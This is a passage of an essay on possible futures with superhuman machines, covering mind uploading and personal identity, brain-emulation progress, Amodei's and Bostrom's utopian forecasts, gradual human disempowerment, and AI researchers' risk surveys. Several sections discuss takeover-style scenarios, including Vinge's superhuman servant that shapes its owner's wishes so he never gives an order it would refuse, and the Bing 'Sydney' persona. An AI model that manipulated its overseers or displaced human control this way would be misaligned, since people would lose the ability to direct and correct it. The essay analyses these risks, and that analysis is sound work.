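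Minsky's essay uses "mind-children" both for people whose brains engineers have rebuilt piece by piece and for entirely new minds. The new minds could think a million times faster than people and start life with whatever knowledge their designers chose. Minsky disliked dividing the future into "us" and "them", but the difference matters to anyone who hopes to live into that future, because a person might survive being rebuilt, whereas the new minds could only succeed us.

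Many people may not want to survive in this way. When Minsky presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, but his scientist friends said they could use many centuries of life.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers learn to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. Each copy, called an "em" (short for emulation), remembers the original person's life and can do the same work, in a virtual office or a robot body. Hanson uses ordinary economics to predict what would happen to workers whom anyone could copy.

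Robin Hanson expects most ems, which are human minds emulated on computers, to descend from fewer than a thousand people, because employers would copy the most productive. Competition between copies would push wages down until they barely covered the cost of the hardware, and ems would work most of their waking hours. They need not be miserable, because virtual reality would make pleasant surroundings cheap and employers would prefer people who enjoy working. But many would live only a few hours. A busy em could copy itself to do one task, and the copy would then either end or retire to a slower, cheaper existence.

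A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person, and the em economy doubles every month or so. Hanson guesses that the era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. That would seem extremely sudden to an ordinary person, though a typical em would experience one or two thousand years of history in that time.

Ordinary people can't earn a living against such competition. Hanson expects them to live mostly outside the crowded em cities, on the income from what they own. Even a small investment would grow enormously in an economy that doubles monthly, but people without property, pensions or charity could starve. The rest would contribute almost nothing and would depend on the ems to respect their property. Hanson thinks the ems probably would, because the same laws protect ems from one another, but it is hard to be confident that those laws would last through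 a thousand years of em politics.

The book's starting assumption has become less plausible since 2016. AI systems now write software and mathematical papers, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. If other kinds of machines take over the work first, employers will have little reason to buy ems.

### Whether the copy is the same person

Chalmers preferred integration with superintelligent machines to the other options he listed, and he examined whether an uploaded person would survive. His two main cases support opposite answers.

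In one thought experiment, a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts up a perfect copy, DigiDave. Dave is still alive in his own body, so few people would say that he is now inside the computer. If the scan had killed him, the copy would have been exactly the same, and it is hard to see how his death could make the copy him. A scan that destroys the brain therefore seems to kill the person and then create a twin.

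In the other case, surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. He talks and behaves as before throughout. If he survives each operation, he survives all hundred and ends up with no brain tissue. The surgeons could do the series in a hundred minutes, or in a second, and there seems to be no speed above which he would die. At the fastest speeds, the series is hard to distinguish from the scan that destroyed his brain, so the two arguments cannot both be right.

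Moravec imagined a patient who stays awake while a robot surgeon replaces the brain, piece by piece, with a simulation. Before the surgeon removes each piece, the patient can press a button to switch between it and its simulation and check that nothing feels different. This check offers limited reassurance, because an accurate simulation would make the patient report no difference whether or not anything had changed.

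Philosophers' answers depend on what they think makes someone the same person over time.

| What makes someone the same person | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Copy made while the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living body | The person dies at some stage | The person dies | Only the original is the person |
| Continuous memory and character | The person survives | The person survives | Both have an equal claim, though they are two people |
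| Being the closest successor | The person survives | The person survives | The original is the person, as the closer of the two |

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that someone continues the person's memories, plans and character, whether or not that someone is strictly the same person. A copy could do this, so anyone who agrees with Parfit can regard all three procedures as about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who wants to wake up tomorrow will probably feel that he has left out what matters most, which is whether they themselves will still be there.

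Hutter is confident that both slow and fast uploading preserve identity. Chalmers was more cautious and wrote that he would be happy to upload as long as he could do it gradually. But the method researchers now use to map a brain's wiring in fine detail is not gradual. They chemically preserve a dead brain and cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

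Chalmers also considered whether a superintelligence might rebuild dead people from records such as their writings and recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They call a model a simulation if it matches someone's outward behaviour, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one, because a diary has far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

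### Minds that copy, merge and grow

Even a person who survives uploading might not survive later changes, such as having parts of their mind copied and merged. Hanson's ems are ordinary minds running fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". Vinge thought strong superhumanity, which can copy and merge parts of the self, gave a better picture of life after the singularity. Minsky similarly imagined a machine that reviews two people's minds and compiles a new one from their shared experience.

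The theories in the table all assume there is a definite person to follow from one day to the next. If two minds pool half of their memories for a project and divide them differently afterwards, there may be no correct answer to who is who. Vinge thought that even the usual ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with only limited communication between them.

Vinge's worry that an immortal mind must outgrow the person it once was applies even to a mind that never merges. He conceded that the later being would still be everything the original was, and vastly more. We don't usually call it a death when a five-year-old grows into an adult with quite different concerns, but human growth slows down, and the growth Vinge describes never has to stop. Parfit's view suggests that what matters in survival would fade gradually, so a person today might have good reason to care about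 their self in a hundred years but very little reason to care about their self in ten thousand years.

Copying minds might also change how people treat a single life. Hutter argues that society values lives partly because they take much effort to produce and replace. If copies were nearly free, he says, governments would stop paying his salary once a digital version of him could do the same research. People might also take up deadly sports, since at worst they would have to wake a backup from the day before. He suggests it might become ethically acceptable to freeze, alter or kill minds at will, and expects the value of a life to fall well before any singularity.

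Hutter may well be right about how people would behave, but the ethical conclusion wrongly treats the price of a mind as a measure of what that mind can lose. He believes that uploaded minds are conscious. If so, a copy deleted at the end of its shift loses its future, however many similar copies remain. The athlete with a backup is a different case, because the loss depends on what survival requires. If it requires only memory and character, the athlete has lost one day, but if it requires the living body, the athlete has died.

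### Whether machines could be heirs

Most parents accept that their children will outlive them and run the world differently. Moravec and Minsky want people to feel the same about machines, and the comparison partly holds. Parents love adopted children, so shared genes cannot be essential. Few people insist that their descendants a million years from now must be human. If people want to pass on their knowledge, curiosity and affection, machines could in principle inherit them.

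But human children also continue the human species, whereas machines might end it. Parents who are content to leave the world to their children have no reason to accept machines taking it instead. Children also share their parents' basic emotions and grow up in their care, while a machine might have nothing in common with its makers. Hardly anyone would call Yudkowsky and Soares's imaginary machine that makes titanium cubes a child, even though it would be a product of human work.

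Minsky didn't think that just any machine would be an acceptable successor. He wanted the long struggle of evolution not to end in "meaningless waste". He asked how many mind-children people should make and who should choose their characteristics, but left both questions open. They are harder to answer than the same questions about a family, because the people who build the machines would be choosing heirs for everyone.

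It also matters whether the machines would be conscious. If they felt nothing, their civilisation could preserve every human book and still contain nobody who enjoyed one. Minsky dismissed philosophers who deny that machines could be conscious, accusing them of assuming some magical spark that nobody can detect. He added that anyone who saw a machine switch between ways of thinking as flexibly as a person does would certainly take it to be conscious. However, an observer could believe this and be wrong.

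Chalmers has a better argument, again based on gradual replacement. If Dave lost his consciousness as circuits replaced his neurons, it would either vanish all at once or fade slowly. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have eliminated it. If it faded slowly, Dave would go on sincerely describing bright colours while hardly seeing them. Chalmers finds it more plausible that Dave would stay conscious.

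The philosopher John Searle disagreed. He thought that a simulated mind need not have any experiences, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so an ordinary digital computer could run a perfect copy of a brain and feel almost nothing. Even if Chalmers is right about machines organised like a brain, his argument gives much less reason to think that the machines AI companies are building, which are designed differently, would be conscious.

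### How far brain emulation and implants have come

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems appeared to announce that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a simulated body, which then produced several kinds of behaviour.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body's software already included routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on and off. Even a random signal could therefore have produced movements that looked like a fly's behaviour. The neural activity shown in the video came from a separate model of the fly's visual system. The foundation would also ask whether an upload carried the memories of one particular fly. It wants brain emulation to succeed, so its criticism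 is hard to dismiss as hostility to the idea.

The wiring maps behind such models are improving quickly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling it "remains out of reach". The table combines their figures with those of Zanichelli and colleagues and The Decoder.

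| Animal | Neurons | Wiring reconstructed | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All | About half of the neurons |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All | Most of the brain, but not every cell separately |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons, about 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

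Even these figures overstate the progress on larger brains. Researchers identified roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample but had fully checked the tracing of only 104. Eon Systems nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely reconstructed contains about 120,000 neurons, and a full map would have to cover nearly 600 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced electron microscopes working in parallel.

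The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. AI is making the tracing cheaper, so cost may not remain the main obstacle.

A wiring map also doesn't show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds. Researchers have to measure these properties in living brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammals' brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how to infer a cell's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. Nobody yet knows how much chemical detail an emulation needs, so Minsky's claim that engineers could ignore most of it is still untested.

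Superintelligent machines might solve these problems much faster than people can. But uploading would then come after the singularity, so people who hoped to join the machines that way would first have to live under them.

Brain implants are closer to practical use, but not closer to merging humans with machines. Vinge thought in 1993 that a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder. He speculated that its electrodes might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was forming.

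The implants of the mid-2020s resemble the modest device he described for patients. Musk's company Neuralink first put its implant into a person in January 2024. By September 2025 the company had reported twelve users, all with severe paralysis, who controlled computers and other devices by thought. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, while Minsky imagined millions. It restores some abilities lost to injury or disease but doesn't increase intelligence.

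## Predictions that humans live on beside superhuman machines

If humans neither die out nor merge with machines, they will have to share a world with them. Forecasts of that world differ mainly in who makes the decisions. In some forecasts, people give the machines orders, while in others people have lost all influence and cannot tell when that happened.

### Humans in charge

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of Anthropic, describes in detail how the first five to ten years with superhuman machines might go if people keep control. He assumes that the machines do what people want, are more intelligent than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, run as millions of copies, and work at ten to a hundred times human speed.

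Amodei thinks such machines would not transform the world within days, because experiments take time, but he expects biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in those five to ten years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that biology needs more ingenuity, which machines could supply, and guesses that such discoveries would then come at least ten times as fast.

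Amodei therefore expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and cure most mental illness. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, and that the human lifespan could double to 150 years. The lifespan forecast is the weakest. It extends the trend of the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. But most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, whereas people could reach 150 only if medicine slowed ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference but still relies on the trend, with some support from drugs that already make rats live longer.

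Amodei also argues that more effective drugs would shorten clinical trials. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The Covid vaccines worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months, and he expects machines to design more drugs that work as well. Trials of drugs that slow ageing would still take decades, however well the drugs worked, unless researchers found a reliable way to measure ageing in the body.

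He is less confident about poverty. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies also grow by 20 percent a year, twice as fast as the East Asian economies he takes as a precedent, and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in five to ten years. Five years of that growth would not be enough, because it would raise income from his starting figure of $2,000 per person to only about $5,000. Ten years would raise it to about $12,400, close to China's income per person of around $13,000 when he wrote.

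Amodei sees no reason to expect that AI will favour democracy, since it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its rivals, and to share the benefits with countries that support it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else, so it matters more whether a country is aggressive than whether it is autocratic. A coalition that has to stay ahead also has less time to check that its machines do what people want, and everything else Amodei predicts depends on that.

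If the forecast came true, the conditions of life would change enormously, but people would still be human and still in control, though less securely than it seems. Amodei expects machines eventually to do nearly all work so cheaply that the present economy no longer makes sense. One replacement he considers is an economy in which AI systems give people resources according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. He wants those judgments to derive ultimately from human values, but people would still depend on the systems for their livelihood.

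Amodei was more worried in his 2026 essays. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he discussed risks including the use of AI to seize power and the concentration of wealth. He also warned of massive job losses, as Axios reported, and wrote that AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if progress continued at its recent pace, which he did not regard as certain. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He wrote that AI had gone in only four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

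Neither essay refutes the medical forecasts. But the parts of the 2024 essay about poverty, work and government rely on institutions that Amodei now describes as far too slow. His colleague Clark told the International Monetary Fund that benefits and dangers can come from the same advance. As AI systems got better at programming, they also got better at cyberattacks, and he thinks nobody can separate the two skills.

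### What people would live for

Amodei doubts that people would find life meaningless just because machines did everything better. He observes that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this hardly seems to bother them. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, even though other people are already much faster. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

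In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a harder case, in which people have developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and used the resulting wealth wisely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he calls most earlier utopias "shallow" because they still contain scarcity and sickness and only handle them better. In a deep utopia, human effort is no longer necessary for anything.

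Amodei's cyclist has to cycle to get fit, but in Bostrom's world tiny robots could condition his body while he slept, and machines could edit new skills into his brain without study. Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes this deep redundancy from shallow redundancy, in which people only lose their jobs. Bostrom thinks a society could cope with shallow redundancy by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, conversation and nature.

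Bostrom has two answers to deep redundancy. The first is that life could be so full of pleasure and beauty that it made up for some loss of meaning, and machines could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. The second is that life might not lose its meaning at all. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody's efforts could do in a deep utopia. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough, and that people would have better opportunities to do this than they have now.

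Hammerton finds the discussion effective but incomplete. Bostrom does not show how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning, and he does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. Artificial purpose is easier to accept, since people already climb mountains they could ascend by cable car. Some efforts might also remain necessary, since a father who wants his daughter to come to dinner does not want a machine in her place, however good its conversation.

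The conditions of life change more in a deep utopia than in Amodei's forecast, and people who let machines edit their brains may also change their nature. Bostrom assumes that people have governed the technology well. But if machines do almost everything better than people, they presumably govern better too, so people would have a reason to let them govern.

### Cared for but not in charge

Vinge hoped that people who stayed unaltered would receive "benign treatment", perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

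He also described a real version of this mastery, in which a willing slave has a thousand times its owner's abilities and can grant every safe wish with 99.9 percent of its time to spare. Even that owner would live in a universe he never really understood. He could not easily tell whether he was the master or only appeared to be, since the two would look the same until the machine refused an order. A machine clever enough to influence what he wanted could make sure he never gave an order it would refuse.

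It isn't obvious why the machines would be kind. Vinge cited a rule he attributed to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger side gains. A machine that expected to meet something stronger than itself might follow the rule in the hope of similar treatment. Without that expectation, it would need another reason to be kind, such as a goal its makers had given it.

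One view is that life would be good if the machines were kind and people were healthy, safe and free to spend their days as they liked. People already depend on power grids and food supplies that few of them understand, and a doctor's greater knowledge does not make patients feel like prisoners. Human rulers have also caused wars and famines that better rulers would have avoided.

The other view is that this is captivity, however comfortable. A patient can refuse treatment or find another doctor, but people under a superintelligence would have no remedy if it stopped providing their comforts. A slave whose owner never mistreats him is still a slave, because the owner could start at any time. On this view, letting people believe they are in charge would make things worse, since they would have no reason to prepare for a change or to object to their position.

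The two sides can agree on what daily life would be like and still disagree about whether being at someone else's mercy is bad even if no harm ever comes of it. The dispute would matter less if people could really refuse such a life, for example by withdrawing to a territory that the machines had no power to enter, but it is hard to see who could enforce such a border. In any case, people would have lost control, and the machines would decide how much else changed.

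### A few humans in charge

Machines that obey people may obey only some of them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* that rulers have so far had to take some account of the people they rule because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate the workers and give the soldiers rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies after two generations of investment in education. Even a totalitarian ruler needs human police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

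AI could remove each of these needs. If machines produced most of the wealth, a government could fund itself by taxing the machines' owners. If machines did the work of police and soldiers, nobody in the security forces could refuse to fire on a crowd, and surveillance might stop the crowd from gathering. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that rely on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens, answer to them less, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

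Vinge quoted the engineer Eric Drexler, who said that with nanotechnology, governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

Amodei hopes that AI will also help people resist dictators. Dictators survive partly by stopping people from discovering how many others oppose them, and he imagines every dissident carrying an AI adviser as skilled as the activists who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. This could work well against a regime that still depends on human officials and police, because they might change sides once they saw how weak its support was. It would do much less against a regime with machine soldiers, which would keep obeying even if everyone knew how widely the government was hated.

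The comparison with oil states is not conclusive either. Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil, and it remained one. So dependence on citizens is not the only thing that restrains a government, and laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway's government still needed human police and officials, so its example doesn't show what would happen to a government that needed neither.

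In this outcome some humans still decide the course of events, so humanity has not strictly lost control. Nearly everyone else has lost whatever say they had, and their living conditions depend on the rulers' generosity. This could happen in a sudden coup or over decades as the rulers replaced their staff.

### Humans slowly pushed aside

Kulveit and colleagues think that the rulers could also lose control. Their argument assumes only that machines steadily become better than people at nearly every job, and that people keep choosing the machines. It doesn't depend on a superintelligence arriving suddenly or on any machine seeking power.

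They begin with the economy. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Companies serve ordinary people because they have money, which most of them earn by working. A company that replaces its staff with AI can grow faster than its rivals, since it can copy a trained AI worker for the price of the computing power. It also avoids payroll taxes and the rules that protect human workers. Young people then have less reason to spend years learning skills that machines are about to acquire, which makes the machines harder to do without.

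Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. The early rise fits Amodei's expectation that people will earn more while machines do 90 percent of a job and people do the rest, though he too thinks this will not last.

The outcome for people depends on who gets the income. People might remain rich through investments or state payments while almost all economic activity served the machines' operations, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming. Owning property may not protect them for long. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost power to entrepreneurs.

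The argument about culture starts from the idea that beliefs and customs compete to spread, much as organisms do. Harmful ideologies have always been limited by their need for living believers to pass them on. If machines also create and pass on ideas, an ideology could spread without keeping any human community alive. Machines could also learn what captivates people much faster than advertisers can, and machine companions with unlimited patience could replace friends.

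In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say it did little harm. It is a small, early example of a pattern spreading between machines partly because they reproduce it easily, but people did most of the spreading, so it is weak evidence of a culture that could continue without human involvement.

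In government, competition with other countries favours whichever state uses AI most. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones. If the laws became too complex for anyone to understand without a machine, voters could still choose between parties but would have little influence on what the state did.

Each of these failures makes the others harder to repair. If the state taxes AI companies to support workers who have lost their wages, the workers can buy food, but they now have a political problem, because they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the state also protects people from manipulative machines by deciding what they may see, it gains power over what they think of the state. Giving voters more power would restrain the government, but it would also make policy more vulnerable to whatever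 had captured the voters' attention. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Human control could end this way without an abrupt break in either sense, because the process might take a generation and would continue present trends. Nobody could name the day it happened, but the change would be as large as in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, where people lose control within months. A forecast that human life as it is known will end therefore doesn't have to include a sudden end. In the relative form, people lose control but may live in better conditions than ever. The absolute form could lead to extinction if people could no longer obtain what they need to live.

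Other writers on gradual change do expect a sudden event at the end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh similarly describes manipulation, insecurity and economic trouble building up slowly until society collapses.

### Whether people would resist

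Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster almost without opposition. He argues that every feedback in their accounts makes the danger worse, while real societies also contain feedback that reduces it, because people notice what is happening to them, form movements and change the rules. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

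Public opposition can restrict even a useful technology, as it has with nuclear power, an example Amodei gives. This is a serious objection to any claim that the outcome is inevitable. But Amodei adds that such collective decisions are the exception. People often complain about new technology and then adopt it when the choice is their own, and individual firms and households make many of the choices that Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as whom to hire or whose advice to take.

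Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They think people can still intervene, and they suggest limits on what AI systems may own, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also propose tracking warning signs, such as labour's share of income and the share of major business decisions that machines make. But they expect most limits on AI to be temporary, because a country that gives up the economic benefits may fall behind one that does not. Jedlička is right that they treat resistance mainly as something people ought to attempt, and say little about when people would resist or how strong they would be.

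Whether resistance succeeds could depend on its timing. A strike works only while employers need workers, and a mass protest works best while the police are human. If wages rise before they collapse, as in the simplified model, most people will have little reason to resist when they have the most power to do so. They may have lost that power by the time they are angry. People who saw the collapse coming could act earlier, which is why Jedlička stresses people's expectations so heavily.

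Expectations can also cause an upheaval. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expected arrival of superhuman machines could similarly set off conflict and sudden political change, which he calls a social singularity. If he is right, frightened people could cause an abrupt break, perhaps before any superhuman machine existed, and the slow process that Kulveit and colleagues describe might never run its course.

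## How likely each outcome is judged to be, and how reliable the forecasts are

Pollsters have mostly asked AI researchers when machines will match people and whether the result will be good or bad. They have rarely asked whether people will merge with machines, or who would be in charge if people survived. Their surveys therefore provide some information about how likely experts think a disaster is, but very little about the chances of the other outcomes.

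### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round of the longest-running of these surveys, which a project led by Katja Grace began in 2016. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

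The team asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The answers averaged 18.3 percent, with a median of 10 percent. Both figures cover either outcome, not extinction alone, and the question set no deadline.

Respondents also estimated when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents thought each had an even chance of happening. The last column gives the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something as bad, though the 2016 and 2022 figures come from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

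| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Extinction or as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

Most respondents are more hopeful than the last column suggests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, in which respondents divided 100 percent among five possible long-run results of machines that can do every task. The median answers were 20 percent for "extremely good", 25 for good on balance, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad and 5 for extremely bad. These add up to only 80 because each median was calculated separately. Zvi's *AI Impacts Survey* reports that in 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad one.

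In the 2016 round, 29 percent of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, while half thought it unlikely. The median respondent saw a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines becoming able to do every task, and an 80 percent chance that it would do so within thirty years.

Those answers are ten years old, and opinion has probably changed. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26 percent thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. Another 21 percent expected this within two years. The poll was small, and a machine can improve itself without setting off runaway improvement. About 49 percent of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in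 the long run, and 29 percent expected it to be bad.

### What an average hides

Newspapers often quote researchers' average estimate of the chance of disaster, which a few high answers can raise considerably. If five researchers answer 0, 1, 10, 25 and 55 percent, the median is 10 percent but the average is 18.2 percent, because the highest answer is larger than the other four combined. If the highest answer were 100 percent instead, the average would rise to 27.2 percent and the median would stay at 10 percent.

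The five invented answers closely resemble the real ones. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that the median answer in 2024 was 10 percent, but a quarter of the researchers put the chance of disaster at 1 percent or less and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. He concludes that outsiders have no expert consensus to follow. That seems right, and neither the average nor the median shows this disagreement.

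The median also exaggerates how far opinion moved between 2023 and 2024. It doubled, while the average rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2024 just 51 percent of the researchers chose 10 percent or more. If a few more in every hundred had answered below 10 percent, the median would have been lower.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the year in which people answer it. In the 2024 round, respondents put the automation of every occupation 56 years after the automation of every task, though occupations are made up of tasks. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both questions are about what will be feasible. Zvi thinks that the two answers contradict each other and that the later date means little. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the two questions and quoting a range.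 For the 2023 answers, this gives a 20 percent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Such a wide range reflects what the researchers know more fairly than a single year does.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The evidence on this is mixed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four differently worded questions gave similar results in 2023. The median was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the fourth, but all four mention extinction or something like it. Portfolio reports that when another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named a threat to humanity's existence. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give disaster a one in ten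 chance and still worry more about what AI is doing now.

### Who answers

Nine tenths of the people invited in 2024 did not reply. In the example above, suppose that five more researchers had ignored the invitation and that each would have answered 1 percent. Including their answers would lower the median from 10 to 1 percent and the average from 18.2 to 9.6 percent. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that nonresponse had skewed the results in a similar way in 2023, when about 15 percent replied, because researchers who find the subject silly may not open the email. The survey team had tried to reduce this bias, and the same reader acknowledged that the team had found no sign that people skipped particular questions for this reason, but nobody knows what the people who never replied would have said.

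The survey could also err in the other direction. Its team thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where the team collected addresses. Researchers at these companies know the newest systems best, but they may have joined because they already expected a great deal from AI.

Groups with different interests in the subject give different forecasts. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled several groups between 2012 and 2014. The median respondent put the chance of human-level machines at 50 percent by 2040–2050 and 90 percent by 2075, and expected superintelligence within another thirty years. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20 percent, while technical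 researchers put it at about 7 percent.

People attending a Harvard event about the risk gave much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their answers to a version of the AI Impacts question, collected before the event began, averaged 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The Harvard question was also about "unimpeded" AI progress, so the audience explains only part of the difference.

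AI experts and the public also differ on milder questions, such as whether AI's effects will be positive. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33 percent of practitioners and 10 percent of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact.

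### Panels that keep score

A one-time survey cannot show whether its respondents forecast well, so the Forecasting Research Institute tries to find out by repeatedly asking the same people about events it can later check. It compares AI experts with the public and with superforecasters, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected human-level AI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it came this century. To count as human-level, the AI had to outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median forecast for AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

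The experts again disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of an earlier expert panel saw an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter saw a 30 percent chance.

He also repeats the claim that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of a world with rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel had actually estimated how many of its own members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone could be sure that progress would fall short of that scenario and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after criticism from readers, according to a comment below its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

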